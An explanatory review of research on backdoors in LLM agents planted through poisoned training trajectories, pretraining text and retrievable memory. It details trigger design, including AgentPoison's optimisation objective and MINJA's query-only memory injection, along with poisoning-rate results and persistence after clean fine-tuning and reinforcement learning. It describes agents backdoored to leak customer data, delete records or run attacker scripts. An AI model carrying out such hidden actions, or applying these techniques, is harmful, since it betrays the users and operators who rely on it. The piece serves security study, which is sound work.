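# Backdoor attacks on AI agents through poisoned training data and memory

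## What is a backdoor in an AI agent, and who could plant one?

A backdoor in an AI agent is a planted rule that makes the agent take an action chosen by an attacker when a certain trigger appears. Without the trigger, the agent behaves normally. An agent is a language model that works in steps, in which it picks an action such as a web search or a command, reads the result, and decides what to do next. Attackers can plant the rule by tampering with the model's training data or with the agent's memory, the stored records it looks up while it works. Researchers first studied backdoors in image recognition and later in language models. Two papers from 2024 extended the idea to agents. *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents* (Yang, Bi and colleagues) poisoned the training data, and *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues) poisoned the memory.

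### The agent loop

Suppose someone asks a shopping agent for black running shoes in size 42 for under 80 euros. The model first writes that it should search the shop's catalog. Researchers call this line of reasoning a thought. The model then runs the search, which is an action, and the shop returns a page of results, which is an observation. The model reads the results, writes a new thought that the third pair fits the budget, opens the product page, finds that size 42 is in stock, and places the order. Thought, action and observation repeat until the model gives its final answer. The full record, from the request to the last step, is called a trajectory.

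Yang and colleagues put this loop into two short formulas. Write *q* for the request, *ta*ᵢ for the thought and action at step *i*, and *o*ᵢ for the observation that follows. Then

$$ta_i \sim \pi_\theta(ta_i \mid q,\, ta_{<i},\, o_{<i}), \qquad o_i = O(ta_i).$$

The model, whose learned weights are θ, draws its next thought and action from a probability distribution that depends on the request and on every earlier thought, action and observation. The environment *O* receives the action and returns an observation, so outside text enters at every step and influences all later steps. The model receives instructions and information through the same channel, and the US standards agency NIST (2025) traces many of the security weaknesses of language-model applications to this flaw.

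### The two conditions of a backdoor

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, define a backdoor as a switch between two ways of behaving. Slightly adapted to the notation above, with *c* for everything the model has in front of it at a given step and θ′ for its weights after the attack, the definition is

$$\pi_{\theta'}(c) = \begin{cases} \pi^{\dagger}(c) & \text{if } c \text{ contains the trigger,} \\ \pi^{\star}(c) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

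The upper line is the malicious policy, which produces the attacker's target action with high probability. The lower line is the ordinary policy, which does what the user asked.

A trigger can be a single odd word or something more complex. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys triggers that range from single tokens to long text templates, topics and cues that cross from one language to another, and suggests thinking of a trigger as a pattern of conditions. For agents, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) adds the content of a web page, the presence of a particular tool, and circumstances that build up over several turns of a conversation.

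A backdoor is hard to notice because the agent behaves normally when the trigger is absent. Developers usually test an agent by giving it tasks and counting how many it completes. If none of the tasks contains the trigger, a backdoored agent can score as well as a clean one. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) therefore warn in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that typical evaluations can miss backdoors altogether. A tester who does not know the trigger can find it only by chance, because there are far too many combinations of words, pages and tools to try them all. Matsuoka also points out that testing a model in a chat window cannot certify how it will behave once it has tools and a memory.

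Measures that recur in the experiments include the poisoning rate and benign performance. The poisoning rate is the share of the training data or memory records that the attacker planted. It depends on which data is counted. In the largest shopping test by Yang and colleagues, the 50 planted trajectories made up 12.5% of the shopping examples but only 2.6% of the whole training set. Benign performance is how well the attacked agent does when no trigger is present, usually measured by its accuracy or the share of tasks it completes.

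The attack success rate is the share of triggered tests in which the attack works. Studies define success differently, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers counted. Boisvert and colleagues require the agent to send data to the attacker's address. Yang and colleagues look for the planted behavior in the agent's thoughts and actions. Chen and colleagues measure three stages: whether all the records the agent looks up are poisoned, whether it then chooses the target action, and whether that action has its intended effect, such as a collision for a driving agent. Their attack scored 82% at the lookup stage and 63% from end to end.

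### Where the rule can live

An attacker can hide a backdoor in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers often build an agent by fine-tuning an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller, specialized dataset of trajectories. If some of those trajectories pair the trigger with the target action, the model learns that pairing along with the rest of the data, and every copy of its weights contains the backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues argue that one compromised model could spread a backdoor to thousands of deployments because many products are built on a few base models.

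The other place to hide a backdoor is the agent's long-term memory, which stores records of past tasks, typically each request and what the agent did in response. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from short-term memory, which holds the reasoning and actions of the current task. For each new request, the agent retrieves the most similar records and adds them to the model's input as worked examples. The model tends to follow these examples, so a bad one can change what the agent does without changing the model's weights.

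The lookup relies on an encoder, itself a trained model, that turns each text into a long list of numbers called an embedding. You can picture each embedding as an arrow, with texts of similar meaning pointing in nearly the same direction. The arrow for a request to refund a train ticket points almost the same way as the arrow for one about getting money back for a rail journey, but in a very different direction from one about booking a dentist. The system uses a measure called cosine similarity to compare the new request's arrow with that of every stored request, then takes the few records that match best. In the agents that Chen and colleagues attacked, the model then receives those records together with the request and chooses its action based on both.

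A planted record does nothing until the system retrieves it. Unlike an attacker who poisons training data, one who poisons memory must therefore make the record rank near the top when the trigger is present and too low to be retrieved when the trigger is absent.

The location also affects repair, because deleting the bad record fixes a poisoned memory but not poisoned weights, and installing a clean model leaves a poisoned memory in place. Researchers disagree about whether memory poisoning counts as a backdoor. Chen and colleagues call their memory attack a backdoor, whereas *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of 98 sources on attacks against agents, puts memory poisoning and backdoors in separate classes. Matsuoka accepts the word for both poisoned weights and poisoned memory, provided writers always say where the rule is stored, and notes that add-ons,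 tool descriptions and configuration files can also hold such rules.

### How a backdoor differs from a prompt injection

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in a web page, email or document, and an agent that reads them during a task follows them. The instructions are gone when the agent starts its next task with an empty context, so the attacker has to supply them again each time.

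Memory can make the effect of a single attack last. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely says the user wants outgoing invoices also sent to a certain address. An agent without memory may leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may store the instruction as a user preference and apply it to every later invoice, long after the email has left its context. To measure the effect, the team added hostile text once, to a single tool result, and then let the agent carry on with ordinary tasks. Each task began with a fresh context plus whatever the memory system retrieved, so the text could influence later tasks only through memory. All five memory systems tested were susceptible, though to very different degrees.

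Training can make an injection permanent in much the same way. If an agent obeys hostile text while a developer records its trajectories, and the developer then trains a new model on them, that model may learn to repeat the action whenever similar text appears. Boisvert and colleagues treat this persistence as the key difference from a one-off injection. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, also classifies attacks by persistence: those that occur within a single model call, those that occur within one session, those that cross sessions through memory, and those whose payload is in the weights or training data.

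### Who could plant one

The most direct way to plant a backdoor is to supply training trajectories. An attacker poses as an honest data provider and slips in some examples in which the trigger leads to the target action. Boisvert and colleagues assume that this attacker controls a small fraction of the dataset and knows which actions the agent's software accepts, because a malformed action would fail. The attacker doesn't need access to the weights or the training run. An attacker might also infiltrate the outside contractors from whom companies gather fine-tuning data, but Souly and colleagues caution that the practical feasibility of this is less well studied.

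A publisher of model weights controls the whole model until its release but has no control afterwards. Developers will download the model and train it further on data the publisher never sees, so the attack works only if the backdoor survives that training. An attacker can also release a smaller file, such as the poisoned adapter that Li and colleagues describe, which is a set of extra weights that users merge into a model they already have.

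The owner of a web page or an online tool can poison an agent's training data without having direct access to it. Many developers let a strong "teacher" agent work through websites and tools, then train a cheaper "student" model on the resulting trajectories. A page owner can hide instructions in the page for the teacher to follow, a method that Boisvert and colleagues call environment poisoning. The attacker also needs some luck, because the teacher has to visit the page and follow the instructions, and the trigger has to appear again once the student is in use.

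Anyone who publishes text on the web could try to plant a backdoor during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for which developers collect text from all over the internet. NIST notes that attackers can also buy lapsed domains that a published dataset still points to and replace the content. Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, while 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. These backdoors made the models produce gibberish, which is very different from a well-formed tool call. The result shows that poisoned pretraining text can plant a backdoor, but not that web text alone could teach an agent a specific action.

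An attacker who can write to an agent's knowledge base can plant a backdoor without training the model. Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who can add a few records, for instance because an outside company hosts the memory or the agent draws on pages that anyone can edit. They also assume the attacker has full access to the encoder while designing the trigger, although triggers they tuned on one encoder often worked on others. The trigger must then appear in the request, which is a harder condition to meet. Dong and colleagues object that an attacker can rarely alter either the memory or other people's requests.

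Their own attacker is an ordinary user who only sends requests and reads the replies, but words the requests so that the agent itself generates misleading records and saves them. In their setting, user feedback decides whether the memory keeps a record, and the attacker is the user giving that feedback. When another person later sends a normal request that mentions, say, a certain patient number, the agent retrieves the bad records as examples. The attack depends on users sharing one memory. If each user has a separate one, the attacker would first have to take over an account. The attack also takes several rounds of interaction, whereas *InjecMEM* (2026) describes an attack that needs only one round and responds to a whole topic instead of a particular term.

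People without much technical skill are already trying some of these routes. Microsoft (2026) reviewed 60 days of links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, intended to make an assistant remember the company as a trusted or preferred source. The companies were real businesses looking for customers, and they hid the prompts behind buttons that offered to summarize a page. Ready-made software for doing this was freely available. Microsoft counted attempts, whose effect varied between assistants and over time. A standing preference for one brand is cruder than a backdoor with a secret trigger, but it enters the assistant's memory by the same route.

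### Why agents raise the stakes

A backdoored chatbot that meets its trigger produces bad text, which a person may still read before anything happens. A backdoored agent can also take harmful actions, such as sending a file, deleting a record or buying the wrong product. The harmful step may sit in the middle of a trajectory whose final answer is correct. Yang and colleagues showed this with an agent that completed its translation tasks but used a tool chosen by the attacker. The possible damage depends on the agent's permissions. Matsuoka stresses that even a backdoored agent cannot erase a database it cannot write to.

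With an agent, the attacker also doesn't have to enter the trigger. In a traditional language-model backdoor, the attacker typically keeps the trigger secret and types it in. An agent can encounter its trigger in an observation, such as a search result that neither the user nor the developer wrote. The trigger can also be an everyday phrase in the request, so that innocent users activate the backdoor during normal work and the attacker never has to be present. A rare phrase stays hidden longer because it is less likely to come up in a developer's tests, but someone has to deliver it.

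Most of the evidence for these attacks comes from laboratories. By August 2026, Matsuoka's search had found no public case in which someone planted a dormant rule in many agents and the agents later took destructive action together, although experiments had demonstrated the separate parts of such an attack.

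## How does poisoned training data plant a backdoor, and does later training remove it?

Fine-tuning teaches an agent by imitation. A developer gathers trajectories of tasks done well, and training adjusts the model's weights so that each recorded thought and action becomes more probable, given everything that came before it. In the notation introduced earlier, training looks for the weights θ that maximize

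$$\mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{i=1}^{N}\pi_\theta(ta_i \mid q,\, ta_{<i},\, o_{<i})\right],$$

where the product runs over the *N* steps of a trajectory and the average 𝔼 runs over all trajectories in the dataset. The objective treats every example alike, poisoned or clean. Yang and colleagues gave the first systematic account of how an attacker can use this. They sorted the attacks by where the trigger appears and by whether the agent's final answer changes.

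### Three ways to poison a trajectory

An attacker who wants a shopping agent to favor Adidas can use the word "sneakers" in a user's request as the trigger. In a clean trajectory, the user asks for sneakers, and the agent searches the whole shop, compares the results and buys the pair that best matches the request. In a poisoned one, the agent's first thought is to look for Adidas, so it includes the brand name in its first search and chooses only among Adidas products. The bad behavior can also start later in the task. For example, an agent told to delete one file might list the directory as usual and then delete everything in it.

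The attacker can instead put the trigger in an observation. The poisoned trajectory then starts with the same request and first search as a clean one. It diverges only when the results page lists Adidas sneakers, which the agent buys even if another pair would suit the user better. The attacker writes only the thoughts and actions, since the shop supplies the page.

A poisoned trajectory can also end with a correct answer. Yang and colleagues used translation requests, which an agent could complete with any of three tools. In the poisoned examples, the agent always called the same one. The user still gets a correct translation, but whoever runs that tool can read the text.

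With a hat over each part that the attacker changes, the trajectories look like this:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{clean:}\quad & (q,\; ta_1, \dots, ta_N)\\
\text{trigger in the request:}\quad & (\hat{q},\; ta_1, \dots, ta_j,\; \widehat{ta}_{j+1}, \dots, \widehat{ta}_N)\\
\text{trigger in an observation:}\quad & (q,\; ta_1, \dots, ta_j,\; \widehat{ta}_{j+1}, \dots, \widehat{ta}_N), \quad j \geq 1\\
\text{changed middle, correct answer:}\quad & (q,\; \widehat{ta}_1, \dots, \widehat{ta}_{N-1},\; ta_N)
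\end{aligned}$$

Here *j* is the number of normal steps before the bad behavior begins. It is zero in the sneaker example, and at least one when the trigger is in an observation, because the agent has to act before it can observe anything.

### The first experiments

Yang and colleagues tested these attacks on LLaMA2-7B, an open model from 2023 that is small and old by current standards. To make the poisoned shopping examples, they instructed GPT-4 to act as the agent and prefer Adidas, and kept the runs where it did so and still scored well. They added 50 of these to 351 clean shopping trajectories, which gives the 12.5% poisoning rate mentioned earlier. They then gave each trained agent 100 requests for sneakers and counted how often its thoughts and actions showed the planted behavior.

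| Poisoned examples | Share of shopping data | Success, trigger in request | Success, trigger in observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 7–9% |
| 5 | 1.4% | 37% | 17% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 51% | 48% |
| 20 | 5.4% | 73% | 49% |
| 30 | 7.9% | 83% | 50% |
| 40 | 10.2% | 100% | 78% |
| 50 | 12.5% | 100% | 78% |

The clean agents score 7–9% in the last column because they sometimes chose Adidas anyway. Even allowing for that, the observation trigger was harder to learn, probably because it is one brand name on a page full of product names, whereas a request always comes at the start of the agent's input. The agent must notice the brand name mid-task and then abandon the comparison it would normally make.

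The attacks lowered the agents' scores on sneaker requests in the shopping benchmark, which measures how well each purchase matches the request. With 50 poisoned examples, the score fell from about 65 to 48 for the request trigger and from 64 to 40 for the observation trigger. But the agents still completed 94% and 89% of these tasks, compared with 86% for the clean agent, so a developer who only counted completed purchases would not have noticed a problem. With a broader set of trigger words that included shirts and boots, success fell to 68% for requests and 61% for observations.

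The translation attack experiments varied the share of the 80 translation examples that used the chosen tool. An attacker can raise this share to 100% because no single example is wrong. Training made the agent more likely to call that tool, and the agent still completed about as many tasks as a clean one.

*BadAgent* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) reported similar results for agents that ran an operating system, browsed the web or shopped. The researchers poisoned half of the training data, using at most 500 backdoor examples. The attacks succeeded at least 85% of the time, with triggers in either the user's input or the environment. After further fine-tuning on clean data, they still succeeded at least 90% of the time.

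### How few examples are enough

An outside contributor could not expect to control anywhere near half of a dataset, so Boisvert and colleagues looked for the smallest amount of poisoned data that would plant a backdoor. One of their agents did customer service for an online shop, looking up accounts and changing orders. The trigger was a passage in a tool's output that read like a routine privacy notice, and it was meant to make the agent send the customer's details to an outside server.

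In a training set of about 4,000 examples, 40 poisoned examples had no effect and 80 gave the attack a 1% success rate. With 100, or 2.5% of the data, the success rate jumped to 97%. For a web-browsing agent trained on 45,000 single steps, the attack needed 225 poisoned examples to work at all, and 454 gave a 99% success rate. A developer who tested a model trained on slightly fewer poisoned examples than the attack needs would find almost no sign of it.

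Using a larger model did not protect against the attack. At a 5% poisoning rate, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on a model with 3 billion parameters and more than 99% of the time on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion. The backdoor also worked in a new domain for the 7-billion-parameter model. After training on poisoned shop data, it leaked data in 82% of airline booking tests that included the trigger, compared with 1% for the 3-billion-parameter model.

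Boisvert and colleagues describe the poisoned agents as completing tasks about as well as clean ones, though their detailed results are slightly less favorable to the attacker. At the 5% poisoning rate, the 7-billion-parameter customer-service agent completed 35% of its tasks, compared with 42% for one fine-tuned only on clean data. But the same model completed 23% before any fine-tuning, so a developer without a clean version to compare against would see a clear improvement and have little reason to suspect the data.

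The wording of the trigger strongly affected how often the attack worked. In the web setting, at a 5% poisoning rate, a 100-token passage of ordinary prose about website accessibility set off the target action in 98% of tests (a token is a word or part of a word). A string of random-looking identifiers of the same length did so in only 8%. Raising the poisoning rate to 25% increased the random string's success rate to 59%, but the agent's task success dropped from 22% to 11%. Boisvert and colleagues suggest that random text lacks the language patterns a model has already learned, so the model needs more examples to link it to an action. Natural text is also harder for defenders to spot in a dataset.

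The target action also affected the result. When the team trained the web agent to visit an attacker's website instead of leaking data, the attack succeeded 69% of the time, but the agent completed only 5% of its tasks because the visit interrupted them. An attack is much easier to hide when the agent sends the data and then continues its task.

### Poisoning through web pages and tools

In those tests, the attacker supplied the trajectories directly. Boisvert and colleagues also tested environment poisoning, in which the poison reaches the training data through a teacher agent. In the customer-service setting, a tool that appeared to keep compliance logs returned instructions to pass on the user's details. In the web setting, the instructions were in page elements invisible to human visitors.

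In the web attack, one model wrote a goal to fit each recorded trajectory, and another kept only the trajectories that made sense for their goal. 1,242 poisoned examples passed both automatic checks and reached a training set of about 54,000 examples (2.3%). The customer-service training set had 200 poisoned examples out of 4,000 (5%).

The student models trained on this data performed the target action in 100% of customer-service tests and 92% of web tests. The trigger was injected text that contained the instructions, so the attack closely resembles ordinary prompt injection. To measure the effect of training, Boisvert and colleagues tried the same text on the student models before training. It worked in 17% of customer-service tests and 41% of web tests, so training on the poisoned trajectories had made the models far more likely to follow the instructions.

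Some of the increase may come from the students' greater skill at carrying out any instruction, because fine-tuning also made them much better at using tools and web pages. A student trained on clean trajectories would have been a better control. The experiment does show that someone with no access to a dataset can influence what a model learns from it, but every test inserted the full instructions, so it doesn't show that a harmless-looking phrase alone could set off the action.

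### What clean fine-tuning removes

Boisvert and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives a developer's own training. They first poisoned models heavily, at rates of 50% for customer service and 25% for web browsing. They then fine-tuned the customer-service models on up to 5,000 clean examples and the web model on its original dataset with the poisoned examples removed. The attack's success rate stayed above 90% for customer service and at 100% for web browsing.

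Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) got a very different result with coding agents in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. Their backdoors initially worked in 100% of tests, but after clean fine-tuning the success rate fell to 8% for a 3-billion-parameter model, 20% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 7% for a 30-billion-parameter model. The tests used 100 partly completed tasks that contained the trigger, and a backdoor succeeded if the model wrote the target command in a single attempt.

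The high initial share of triggered examples in Boisvert and colleagues' test can't fully explain the gap, because Zhan and colleagues also used triggered examples for half of the data that planted the backdoor. The amount of clean training may matter more. Zhan and colleagues updated their models' weights 3,000 times during clean training. The largest customer-service run made only about 310 updates, in two passes through 5,000 examples in batches of 32. Its learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, was also a tenth of the rate used to plant the backdoor. The studies used different tasks, triggers and models, so neither result gives a general rate of backdoor survival.

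A backdoor that works 7% or 20% of the time is still dangerous in an agent that handles thousands of tasks. More clean training on the same data reduced the rate further in the 7-billion-parameter model, but not to zero. Zhan and colleagues also warn that an attacker who expects clean training can prepare a backdoor to survive it better. However, planting the backdoor reduced the share of coding tasks their 30-billion-parameter model solved from 34% to 7%, a drop most developers would notice.

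Further training can also change which action a backdoor's trigger sets off. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a second, known backdoor into agents that already had one, and the old trigger sometimes began to set off the new action.

### Why reinforcement learning leaves it in place

Developers often follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that score well. Boisvert and colleagues applied a common version called group relative policy optimization to a customer-service agent poisoned at 5%. For each task, the model makes a group of attempts. Each attempt *i* receives a reward *r*ᵢ, here 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if it did not. In its standard form, the method compares that reward with the rest of the group:

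$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s_r},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $s_r$ its standard deviation. Training makes the steps of an attempt more probable when $A_i$ is positive and less probable when it is negative.

Suppose the agent changes a customer's order in two attempts, but in one of them it first sends the customer's details to the attacker. Both attempts earn a reward of 1, so they have the same $A_i$, and training doesn't favor the one without the leak. In the actual experiment, the model had even less chance to unlearn the backdoor, because none of the 200 training tasks contained the trigger. The agent never leaked data during training, so there was no bad action to penalize.

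After three passes through the tasks, the agent completed 45% of its clean test tasks, up from 35%. The attack success rate fell only from 99.7% to 99.6%. Boisvert and colleagues suggest that a reward for each intermediate step might do better, but they did not test one. Such a reward would still work only if the trigger appeared during training.

Zhan and colleagues found the same pattern at much lower levels. The success rates left after fine-tuning were 8%, 20% and 7%, and reinforcement learning on coding tasks changed them to 7%, 20% and 8%. When they placed the trigger as early as possible in the task, the rate for the 30-billion-parameter model rose from 6% to 12%. The rise amounts to six more successes in 100 tests, and they have no explanation for it.

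### Starting from poisoned web text

All of these attacks enter after pretraining, but the web text used in pretraining can also be poisoned. Souly and colleagues had done this only to make models produce gibberish. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed that it can also teach an agent a specific action, in this case issuing a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then turned each model into a command-line agent using only clean data, through fine-tuning, training on human preferences between pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning.

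They compared two triggers: a rare string of characters that does not occur in ordinary text, and any file path containing a certain company's name, which could appear in a user's own request. The agent made 32 attempts at each of about 1,000 test requests. In the headline figure, a request is a success if at least one attempt contained the target command. The table gives this figure and the average success rate of a single attempt, both measured after all the clean training.

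| Model size (parameters) | File path, at least 1 of 32 | File path, single attempt | Rare string, at least 1 of 32 | Rare string, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues prefer the 32-attempt figure because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. The single-attempt figure is fairer for comparison with the other studies, but it varied widely between the three training runs behind each average. For the 4-billion-parameter model, it ranged from 37% to 62% with the file path and from 0.2% to 4% with the rare string.

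The gap between the triggers fits the finding that natural text is easier to learn, but the test requests also differed. The file paths appeared in requests to set up software, where downloading a script is a plausible step. The rare string appeared in unrelated tasks, from which the team had removed requests to download or install anything. The poisoned agents almost never produced the command in the trigger-free controls, which used general command-line requests and the rare-string tasks. The team did not report results for the same setup requests with a different path, so it is unclear how much of the 92.7% depends on the company's name.

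How the poisoned documents were written had the largest effect. Some demonstrated the behavior through an invented conversation in which the user's message contained the trigger and the assistant answered with the command. Others stated the rule in ordinary technical prose, such as a note on a software change saying that a certain path calls for the command. With the file-path trigger at 4 billion parameters, stating the rule gave 92.7%, compared with 3.2% for demonstrating it. Hu and colleagues think that a demonstration teaches a habit of replying, which later training on clean conversations can overwrite. A stated rule may be stored more like a fact, and clean training never contradicts it.

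This could also explain why the backdoor became stronger during clean training. With the stated rule and the file path, the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate was 30% after pretraining, when it had not yet learned to hold a conversation. The rate rose to 92% after fine-tuning and then stayed almost level. The model had learned the format it needed to act on the rule from the developer's own clean data.

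Attack success rose with model size in every setting, although all three models were trained on the same amount of poisoned data. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, but the largest model they tested had 4 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models have, and results from three sizes are weak evidence of a trend.

The number of poisoned documents also matters more than the earlier gibberish experiments might suggest. In single training runs with the rare string, 2,500 poisoned documents gave the 4-billion-parameter model a success rate of 1.4% over 32 attempts and 0.07% for a single attempt. With 250 documents, which had been enough for gibberish at every model size, none of the models tested produced the command.

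## How can poisoned memory plant a backdoor without any training?

An agent with long-term memory can acquire a backdoor without any change to its weights, because the model imitates the past records that the agent retrieves. The attacker has to make the agent retrieve the planted records only when the trigger is present. In AgentPoison, Chen and colleagues did this by optimizing the trigger.

### How AgentPoison chooses a trigger

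Each record pairs a past request *k* with its solution. Write *E* for the encoder that produces the embeddings. The cosine similarity between a new request *q* and a stored one is then

$$\text{similarity}(q,k) = \frac{E(q)\cdot E(k)}{\lVert E(q)\rVert\,\lVert E(k)\rVert}.$$

The agent retrieves the *K* records with the highest values. The attacker adds a few records whose requests contain the trigger and whose solutions show the target action. For the attack to work, any request with the trigger must be close to the planted records, whatever else it asks for, and normal requests must be far from them.

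The objective has four parts. Uniqueness pushes triggered requests away from normal ones. Write *q* ⊕ *x* for a request with the trigger *x* inserted, *Q* for a sample of ordinary requests, and *m*₁ to *m*ₙ for the centers of the clusters that the normal stored requests form. The uniqueness loss is

$$L_{\text{uni}}(x) = -\frac{1}{n\,|Q|}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{q\in Q}\lVert E(q\oplus x)-m_i\rVert .$$

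Because of the minus sign, the loss falls as triggered requests move further from those centers. Compactness pulls the triggered requests toward one another:

$$L_{\text{cpt}}(x) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\lVert E(q\oplus x)-\bar{E}(x)\rVert ,$$

where $\bar{E}(x)$ is the average embedding of all the triggered requests. The attacker looks for the trigger that minimizes $L_{\text{uni}}+\lambda L_{\text{cpt}}$, with λ setting the balance between the two.

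The other two parts constrain the search. The target-action part requires the model to choose the attacker's action with high enough probability when given the triggered request and the retrieved records. The coherence part requires the triggered request to read like plausible text, as measured with a small language model.

A language model writes a short starting phrase that suits the agent's task. The search then picks one token of the phrase and estimates which replacements would lower the first two losses, using the gradient, which shows how the losses respond to small changes. It drops candidates that read badly or make the target action less likely, keeps the best few phrases, and repeats this until it finds no further improvement.

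Chen and colleagues also ran the search with parts of the objective removed. For a question-answering agent, the full method filled the lookup with planted records in 66% of tests. The figure fell to 39% without compactness and to 26% without uniqueness.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but two are enough to show the geometry. In this example, every embedding is an arrow of the same length, so only its angle matters. The agent's memory holds three normal records and two planted ones, and the agent retrieves two of them for each request. A normal request points at 25°, and adding the trigger moves it to 119°.

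| Stored record | Angle | Similarity to normal request (25°) | Similarity to triggered request (119°) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal A | 10° | 0.97 | −0.33 |
| Normal B | 30° | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Normal C | 50° | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| Planted 1 | 118° | −0.05 | 1.00 |
| Planted 2 | 122° | −0.12 | 1.00 |

The normal request retrieves B and A, so the agent behaves as usual. The triggered request retrieves both planted records, so the model's context contains only examples of the target action.

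If the trigger were not unique enough, the planted records might sit at 43° and 47°, among the normal ones. An ordinary request at 40° would then retrieve both, and the agent would misbehave without the trigger. If the triggered requests were not compact enough, one might land at 80°, where its best match is normal record C (0.87) and only one planted record is in the top two. The attacker also needs at least as many planted records as the agent retrieves. An agent that retrieved three records in this example would get C along with the two planted ones, so it would still see one good example.

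### What the AgentPoison tests measured

Chen and colleagues attacked three agents, each built once on GPT-3.5 and once on a Llama 3 model, both now long outdated. They tested each version with two kinds of encoder, for twelve setups in all. The driving agent had about 23,000 past experiences in memory, the question-answering agent 10,000 Wikipedia passages, and the health-record agent about 700 past tasks. They tried to make the driving agent stop suddenly, the question-answering agent follow a corrupted line of reasoning, and the health-record agent delete a patient's data.

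For the driving agent, the team took past cases in which stopping had been the right decision and added the trigger to the request. They left the solutions unchanged, so every planted record showed a sensible action, much like the correct translations in the training attack described earlier. For the other two agents, they changed the solutions as well.

The table averages the four setups for each agent.

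| Agent | Planted records | All retrieved records planted | Target action, once retrieved | End-to-end effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 20 | 81% | 80% | 58% |
| Question answering | 4 | 64% | 43% | 69% |
| Health records | 2 | 98% | 55% | 62% |

Across all twelve setups, the average success rates were 81.2% for retrieving planted records, 59.4% for taking the target action once they were retrieved, and 62.6% for the end-to-end effect. Accuracy on requests without the trigger fell by only 0.74% on average.

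The abstract of the published NeurIPS version gives an average attack success rate of at least 80% "on each agent". This figure matches the overall retrieval rate, which measures whether the agent found the planted records, not whether harm followed. The question-answering agent's retrieval rate was below 80%. The abstract also puts the poisoning rate below 0.1%, but two planted records among about 700 come to nearly 0.3%.

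The end-to-end figure also has problems. Multiplying the retrieval and target-action rates within each setup gives an average of about 49%, so many of the end-to-end successes must have happened some other way. Some could have come from lookups that returned a mix of planted and normal records. Others were probably ordinary mistakes, because the question-answering tests counted any wrong or unhelpful answer as a success.

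With one encoder, the Llama 3 question-answering agent was already wrong 52.5% of the time without an attack. The attack success rate was 72.3%, so about 20 percentage points can be attributed to the attack. In the other three question-answering setups, the same subtraction leaves 24 to 30 points. A rival attack in the same comparison filled the lookup with planted records in only 1.2% of tests and never produced the target action after doing so. Its end-to-end success rate was still 45.1%, slightly below the unattacked agent's 49% error rate.

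The driving tests counted an attack as successful if the agent's planned path over the next three seconds strayed too far from a reference path. No car crashed, even in simulation, and the team did not report how often an unattacked agent's path strayed that far. The health-record result is clearer, because an agent is unlikely to issue a deletion command by accident. But with Llama 3 and one of the encoders, the agent issued the command in 69% of all tests, while it announced the deletion in its reasoning in only 8% of the cases where it had retrieved planted records. The 8% figure is the target-action rate, which evidently missed many of the harmful outcomes in that setup.

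The retrieval figures are the strongest evidence. They show that a handful of poisoned records can dominate the lookup in a memory of thousands, because the optimized trigger moves the query to a region of the embedding space that has no normal records.

### What the attacker needs

Knowledge of the encoder is the easiest of AgentPoison's requirements to relax. Chen and colleagues tuned triggers on each of five open encoders and tested them on the others and on an OpenAI encoder that outsiders can query but not inspect. The triggers generally transferred well, and best between encoders trained in similar ways. The researchers attribute this to encoders trained on similar text, which tend to leave the same regions of the embedding space empty. An attacker could therefore tune a trigger on a free public encoder and use it against a private one.

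Delivering the trigger remains the harder part. The optimized phrases were two to six tokens long, but they were so odd that a user was unlikely to type one by chance.

### Getting the agent to write its own bad records

Dong and colleagues carry out their MINJA attack through ordinary requests, without write access to the agent's memory or an inserted trigger. The attacker picks a term that the victim will mention anyway and aims to make the agent treat every request about it as a request about something else. For example, a doctor who asks for one patient's prescriptions would get another patient's.

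An agent normally has no reason to make such a switch, so the attacker supplies one. The attacker sends an ordinary request about the victim's term and adds a plausible, administrative-sounding reason to use the other term. The agent repeats this reason as the first step of its own reasoning and completes the task with the wrong term. Dong and colleagues call this first step a bridging step because it links the request to the answer for a different request. The agent then saves the request together with its reasoning.

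With the added remark still in it, the saved request would poorly match what another user is likely to ask. The attacker therefore resends the request several times, leaving out a little more of the remark each time. The agent retrieves its own earlier records as examples and keeps making the switch even as the remark disappears. In the end, the memory contains a request that looks entirely normal, paired with reasoning that leads to the wrong patient. Since this method uses no optimized trigger, the attacker doesn't need to know the encoder either. The attack worked about equally well with all six encoders the team tried on the health-record agent.

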